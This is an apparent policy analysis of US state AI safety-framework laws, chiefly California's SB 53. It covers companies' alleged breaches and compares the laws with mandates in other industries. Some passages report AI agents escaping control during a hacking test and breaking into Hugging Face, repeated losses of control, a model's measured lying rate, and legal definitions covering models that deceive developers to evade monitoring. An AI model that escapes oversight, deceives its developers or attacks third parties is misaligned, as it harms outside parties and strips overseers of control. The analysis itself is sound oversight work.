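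At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They would set thresholds for severe risks, explain what they would do when a model crossed one, and hold a model back if they couldn't make it safe enough. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by then, and finished a fuller version six months late. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the draft consisted largely of placeholders.

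No American law required a framework when Meta and xAI first published theirs. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed a broad safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A public promise with a deadline was apparently enough to get these two reluctant developers to publish, though the approaching EU duties may have helped. SB 53, the narrower bill that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, therefore had little to do with why their frameworks exist. It could still change what frameworks contain and whether companies follow them. California's legislature gave much the same reason for passing it, noting that the major developers already published frameworks but that some reported too little or inconsistently.

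### What California requires

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full statute, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the cluster that reached the EU threshold in twelve days would need almost four months to reach California's. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

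A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- safeguards for models that reach them
- assessment by outsiders
- protection of unreleased weights
- risks from the company's own internal use of its models.

The risks are catastrophic ones, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU's Code, is not included.

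With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

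The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. They can report anonymously inside the company and get monthly updates. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

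Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is 1 million dollars per violation. A fine of that size is large enough to make a company write a document, but too small to make it adopt an expensive technique. The misuse test described earlier has a net cost of 8 million dollars a year, so a developer facing a single 1 million dollar fine would save money by skipping the test, even if it were certain to get caught.

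### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking California's, with a few important differences. The original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hochul's office announced final limits of $1 million and $3 million.

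| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty of large developers | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
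| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's law has no whistleblower chapter like California's, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules. The regulator might use that power to specify what a framework must contain, which California's SB 53 mostly leaves to the developer.

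Illinois went further in checking developers' safety practices by requiring yearly independent audits. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026.

Republicans in Washington have tried repeatedly to override such laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. After a second attempt, in the annual defense bill, 36 state attorneys general objected (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left the provision out. President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that threatens states with Justice Department lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher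 points out that it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its own law after these events. California was still working out how to implement SB 53 when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined its options in November 2026. Congress could still override SB 53, which by its own terms doesn't apply to anything that federal law preempts.

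### A duty that needs no signature

Meta could refuse the EU's Code and xAI could sign only one chapter of it, but SB 53 applies to both without their agreement. California is therefore a better test of how reluctant developers respond to a mandate. SB 53 requires every large developer to cover the same ten subjects in public, whereas a company outside the EU's Code can argue for its own way of meeting a general duty, mostly in confidential letters to the AI Office.

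A developer can still fall outside the law if its models stay below 10^26 operations, and only the developer knows the exact count. By the rule of thumb used earlier, Meta's Muse Spark would cross that threshold with 30 trillion tokens of training data if it used about 560 billion parameters for each token. It may not use that many, though later training also counts. Meta's more capable Muse Wonder is more likely to cross the threshold. xAI is more clearly covered, because its own framework states that it complies with the law. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered.

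### The frameworks before and after

Before safety frameworks became compulsory, the leaders' frameworks were not much better than those of the reluctant developers. In July 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI scored companies' risk management at 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta and 18% for xAI.

| Developer | Main risks covered in 2025 | What changed around or after January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
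| Anthropic | Weapons of mass destruction, AI that speeds up AI research | A separate legal framework that also covers cyberattacks and loss of control |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | A separate legal framework that adds nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
| Meta | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Loss of control added |
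| xAI | Misuse for weapons, loss of control | Statement of compliance with SB 53 added |

Three of the four frameworks now list more risks. Meta added loss of control, and SB 53 is a likely reason, since the law names it as a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't mention manipulation, so it is a poor explanation for OpenAI's addition of that category. The contents list of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same four risk categories as the EU's Code. The framework also uses both the EU's term "systemic risk" and California's "critical safety incident", so OpenAI evidently wrote one document for both jurisdictions.

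Companies differ more in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. Meta's 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model above "moderate" risk and called for stopping development at "critical". Meta was still using "moderate" when it released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026. xAI had already exempted a coding model from its 50% limit on lying. Gallagher notes that the later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. OpenAI's legal framework assigns each model a risk tier from one to three in every category and attaches safeguards to each tier.

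Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the original safety framework, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic instead published a much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. In Gallagher's reading, this framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

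Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, added that the old version put the company under enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. The worry is serious, since a test is unreliable if the people running it can't accept one of the possible results. But it is also a reason to have somebody else run the test, which Anthropic could have done without dropping its commitment to pause.

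SB 53 does nothing about the problem Kaplan described, because it doesn't require Anthropic's competitors to pause either.

The law requires companies to describe how they use third parties for testing but lets them decide how much to use them. xAI released its Grok 4.5 model card six months after this requirement took effect, and the card's safety sections include no outside testing. OpenAI's legal framework has a chapter on input from external experts.

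Internal use is harder to compare. SB 53 probably changed the most here, since companies had little commercial reason to report regularly to a state office on what their unreleased models might do. But these reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public can read that a company has a procedure for internal use but can't check whether it works.

### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the research Gallagher describes, made the first public accusation within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI hadn't applied the safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods.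 Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its wording was "ambiguous".

The accusation of September 2026 is harder to answer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI promised risk tiers in May but had published none for its major releases since then, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and pointed to evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework. Those evaluations did give Astra the highest possible rating for cyber risk, but according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. The safeguards in the legal framework also depend on the risk tier, so without a published tier, nobody outside the company can tell which safeguards OpenAI had promised to apply.

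The Midas Project has accused Google as well. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. In February 2026, its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first pointed to its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had run additional ones. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

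These are a campaigning group's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The attorney general doesn't seem to have announced any penalty under SB 53 as of early December 2026.

### A break-in below the reporting threshold

SB 53's incident-reporting rules faced their first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

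The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and the lowest threshold is bodily injury. A break-in that exposes data and hurts nobody doesn't qualify unless it does more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, which is arguably not a test of that kind. LawAI, a legal research institute, therefore considers it far from clear whether the break-in was reportable. New York and Illinois define these incidents identically, so their laws have the same gap.

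SB 53 covers a model's development and internal use, but it sets the harm threshold so high that a company can lose control of hundreds of agents for two days without clearly having to tell anyone. In the EU, the dispute is over whether the law covers models in testing at all.

OpenAI then asked for a stricter law, though it had opposed the original bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been sincere, but OpenAI was also tightening its test environments by then, and a stricter law would make its rivals pay for similar work. In September, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, joined lawmakers from New York and Illinois in asking companies for another voluntary commitment, an industry-wide safety pact.

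### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had strict controls. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit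 singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Bonta's choice to use older laws instead of SB 53 makes sense. State officials had already concluded that the attack wasn't reportable under SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. The fines may be small, at $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. Counting each of 80 incidents once would bring the total to $400,000, though a court could also count misleading statements to customers.

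Four nonprofits have used the Unfair Competition Law against more companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The nonprofits could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can do that.

### Does the duty reward vague promises?

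A company that writes its own rules and is penalized only for breaking them has an incentive to promise little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it's "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and then kept its detailed commitments out of the document that the law enforces. OpenAI defended itself over GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its own text ambiguous. Both approaches have worked so far, and lawyers at other companies have probably noticed.

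Still, outsiders can check a developer's conduct against the text it published. The Midas Project could point to the missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised them in writing, and OpenAI can't delete that promise without publishing the change and a justification. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the legally required framework. Anthropic may weaken its voluntary policy whenever it likes, but it can't knowingly misrepresent whether it follows that policy.

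Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks it is a strength that the laws don't prescribe the frameworks' content, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to write good technical standards. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers shouldn't write the standards, but doesn't think the companies should either.

The reply holds for precise promises but does little about vague ones. The best evidence against the objection is OpenAI's tiers, a fairly precise promise that OpenAI wrote after the duty began, when it could have written a vague one. It probably did so because the EU's Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers. The EU and California rules may work better together than either does alone, because the Code requires a company to be specific, mostly in confidence, and California requires it to publish a framework and follow it.

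The newest state laws concentrate on verification. Besides the audits in Illinois, California passed laws in September 2026 creating a framework for independent verification organizations and a public registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An auditor would have quickly caught OpenAI's missing tiers. But Gallagher expects that an auditor checking Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find nothing wrong, because the framework is so easy to satisfy. Of the three states' regulators, New York's seems best placed to fix weak frameworks, if it uses its rulemaking power to set minimum contents for them.

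## What do other industries show about voluntary and compulsory safety practices?

California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and covers only a handful of companies, so there is too little data for statistical analysis. Other industries have had voluntary programs and safety mandates for decades, and some have records on hundreds of companies or hospitals.

### Chemical companies that promised to pollute less

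After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Americans tended to blame the whole chemical industry. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a program of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members graded their own progress each year. No outsider checked the grades, and the association had never expelled a member for failing.

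The program required managers to assess their risks, write an emergency plan and train their staff. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out in *Management-Based Strategies* that it didn't require any particular accident-prevention technology or level of safety. AI safety frameworks have much the same form.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. US factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government from 1987, so the data covered members and non-members and began before the program did. King and Lenox used reports up to 1996 from 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

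Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler models they improved significantly more slowly. The difference stopped being significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so without the non-members for comparison, Responsible Care would have looked like a great success. The study of the White House promises had no comparison group.

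Members had little reason to improve faster, because a company got the benefit of the label whether or not it did the work. After an accident, it could point to the program as proof that it followed accepted practice. That protection is most useful to companies with poor records, and the companies that joined did pollute more than was normal for their sectors. The members shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect with public relations as well as with real improvements.

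The same could happen with an AI pledge that anyone can sign and nobody checks, though a famous AI developer would find it harder to go unnoticed than one of 1,500 chemical companies. The bigger difference is that AI has no compulsory public record of harm covering both signatories and non-signatories, so a pledge could fail in the same way without anyone being able to prove it.

Self-regulation seems to have worked better in the US nuclear industry. King and Lenox report that the industry's association twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The EU's Code is more like this than like Responsible Care, because the AI Office can fine companies under the law behind the Code.

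The chemical industry later made its program stricter. In its reply to the research, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry mentioned a new mandatory security program with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King lists impartial checks and pressure from governments or campaigners among the features that effective programs share.

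### Drug trials with a deadline but no fines

Drug companies and universities often leave disappointing trials unpublished, which makes treatments look better than they are. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on a public registry, usually within a year of collecting the main data. Regulations that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers. By 2020, the maximum fine was $12,103 a day, so a sponsor a year late could owe about $4.4 million.

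In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) searched the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them (40.9%) on time and 964 late, and had not reported the other 1,523. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. The researchers found no record of any fines, although they estimated that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have collected more than $4 billion. In the adoption formula, F was large and p was close to zero.

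The duty to report trial results probably had some effect even without fines. Many sponsors, especially companies, submitted their results just before the deadline, which suggests they were responding to it. A study from before the 2017 regulations found that only 13.4% of trials reported on time. That study included some trials the law didn't cover, so part of the increase since then may come from better counting. The share reported on time also stopped rising in July 2018, six months after the first deadlines.

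Enforcement has since been gentle. The FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused a petition to impose fines (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*). By spring 2026 it had sent 232 of these warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). That March it reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to report results. By its own analysis, 29.6% of eligible studies had no results (Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026)). If this figure is comparable to the earlier one, the share of missing results fell by less than seven percentage points in six and a half years. The FDA sent its latest letters to two biotech companies in October (Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

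The nearest AI equivalent is the EU's training-data summary, which is also cheap to produce but which companies would often rather not publish. Most developers published nothing until the Commission was about to gain the power to fine them. The trial figures suggest compliance could fall again if the Commission issues no fines.

The AI rules are harder to enforce than the trial-reporting rules for two reasons. Anyone can use the trial registry to work out which results are late, and DeVito and colleagues run a website that does so every day, but no public list shows which AI models require a safety report to the AI Office, and the reports are confidential. A regulator can also easily establish that a deadline was missed, but has to argue about whether a safety test was "state of the art".

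Sponsor size also mattered. The sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the smallest sponsors' odds of reporting on time, presumably because they employ staff to handle reporting. Large AI developers should likewise find paperwork easier than small ones, whether or not they agree with the rules.

### Seat belts in Britain

Britain has required new cars to have front seat belts since the late 1960s, and the government spent much of the 1970s urging people on television to wear them. About 40% of drivers did. Wearing them became compulsory on 31 January 1983, and within months more than 90% were wearing them. The belts and the advice had not changed, so the law must have caused nearly all of the increase. Deaths and serious injuries among drivers fell by roughly a fifth.

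Seat belt use was an easy case for a mandate. Cars already had belts, wearing one cost nothing, and it protected the person who had to put it on. A belt also works equally well whether or not the driver resents wearing it. Police could see through the windshield whether a driver was wearing one.

Among AI safety techniques, content marking is the most like seat belts, because it is also easy to check. Most other techniques lack the advantages of seat belts. A safeguard against misuse costs the developer money and mainly protects other people. Unlike a seat belt, it also goes out of date, because people who want help with a weapon look for ways around filters. Britain could measure the effect of seat belts from thousands of road casualties a year, but the worst AI risks have no accident record.

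### A checklist that stopped working when everyone used it

Surgical teams can follow a safety rule without getting its benefit. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist that teams go through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room, with steps such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The checklist is the closest parallel to many AI safety techniques because it is cheap and free to copy, and its effect depends on how seriously people take it.

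In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, and deaths fell by almost half. Hospitals around the world soon adopted it. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. Although the rule only required reporting, it had the effect of making hospitals adopt one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered 101 hospitals, 37 of which started using a checklist in April 2010. After June 2010, hospitals in the province always reported using one in at least 98% of operations.

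| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Introduction | Local leader, researchers' visits, full-time data collector | Left to each hospital |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have helped there. The figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, and if the small observed fall was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months. But they do rule out a fall as large as the one in the eight hospitals. The many low-risk day surgeries in Ontario's figures can't explain the difference, because the death rate among patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

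One explanation is that hospitals complied only on paper. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance, often by having a nurse note whether the team had completed the checklist. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted the near-perfect scores in an editorial covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell sharply only among patients whose checklists were complete. Some of that gap must be due to differences between the patients, since teams have less time for a checklist in an emergency. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* also found incomplete use.

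Poor training is a related explanation. Ontario didn't require formal team training, and most studies that found large effects had combined the checklist with training or a broader safety program. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational program or special effort to introduce the checklist, so training wasn't absent, though it may have been limited.

Short follow-up seems the weakest explanation. The main comparison covered only three months of operations, starting three months after each hospital introduced the checklist, but longer periods gave similar results, and Haynes and colleagues had started counting in the first week of use.

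Finally, the first study may have overstated the checklist's benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no control group, and the staff knew that researchers were studying them, which can itself improve performance. One of their hospitals carried out all six of the measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after it adopted the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might explain the fall, since team briefings were new there, but so might extra attention or luck. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. But when Norwegian researchers later randomized the order in which surgical departments in two hospitals adopted the checklist, the complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Some doctors who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada also rejected the Ontario study's method and conclusions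 in a reply published by Longwoods.

Three earlier studies taken together suggested that the checklist cut deaths by 43%. With an effect that large, Ontario's fall of about 9% would suggest that surgical teams used the checklist properly in about one operation in five. If they used it properly in 98%, as the hospitals reported, it probably saves far fewer lives than the early studies suggested. The hospitals' figures and the early results can't both be right, and most likely both were too high.

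An AI developer that invents a safety test resembles the eight hospitals in that its staff believe in the test and want to know the result. A reluctant developer that runs the same test because a law requires it may choose easy questions, stop early and file a report that looks the same. Researchers needed data from more than 200,000 operations to find that near-universal use of the surgical checklist in Ontario had brought no clear benefit. There will never be enough attempted biological attacks to measure the effect of an AI safety test in this way.

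A tester can attack the same AI model with a safeguard switched on and then off, a comparison that isn't possible for surgical checklists because nobody can repeat the same operation on the same patient. A regulator with access to both versions of a model could therefore directly measure the effect of a safeguard against misuse.

### When did the mandates work?

To work, a mandate needed both a believable penalty and a way for others to see who had complied. Anyone can see which drug trials are late in reporting their results, but that alone didn't get the missing results published. The penalty didn't have to be a fine, since Ontario's hospitals seem to have responded to the prospect of being compared publicly.

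Even then, people did what the authorities measured. That was enough with seat belts, because wearing the belt itself protects the driver. But with the checklist, Ontario counted completed lists, which did not ensure that teams took the care patients needed. The table applies this distinction to four AI requirements.

| AI requirement | Can outsiders see compliance? | Does compliance lower risk by itself? | Closest case |
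|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark on images | Yes | Partly, since people can remove the mark | Seat belts |
| Training-data summary | Yes | No, but others can use the information | Trial results |
| Published safety framework | The text, but rarely the conduct | No | Responsible Care |
| Misuse test before release | Rarely | Only if testers try hard and the developer acts on the result | Surgical checklist |

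The most important AI duties are in the bottom two rows. A law could make them more like seat belt rules by requiring a result instead of an activity. For example, it could require that outside testers with a fixed budget fail to get a model's help with a chemical attack. China's pass marks already work this way for political content, though developers there write and grade their own tests. Such a rule would cost more to enforce than a reporting duty, and the AI Office's small evaluation unit would have to hire or accredit outside testers.

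The British law was also easier to write because seat belt technology was stable. Parliament could require belts in 1983 and leave the rule largely alone, because good designs remained adequate for decades. A fixed budget for attacking an AI model might be a demanding standard at first but trivial a year later, so someone would have to keep revising it. A law can't yet sensibly require a particular test result for loss of control, so regulators will have to judge how thoroughly a developer has looked for the problem.
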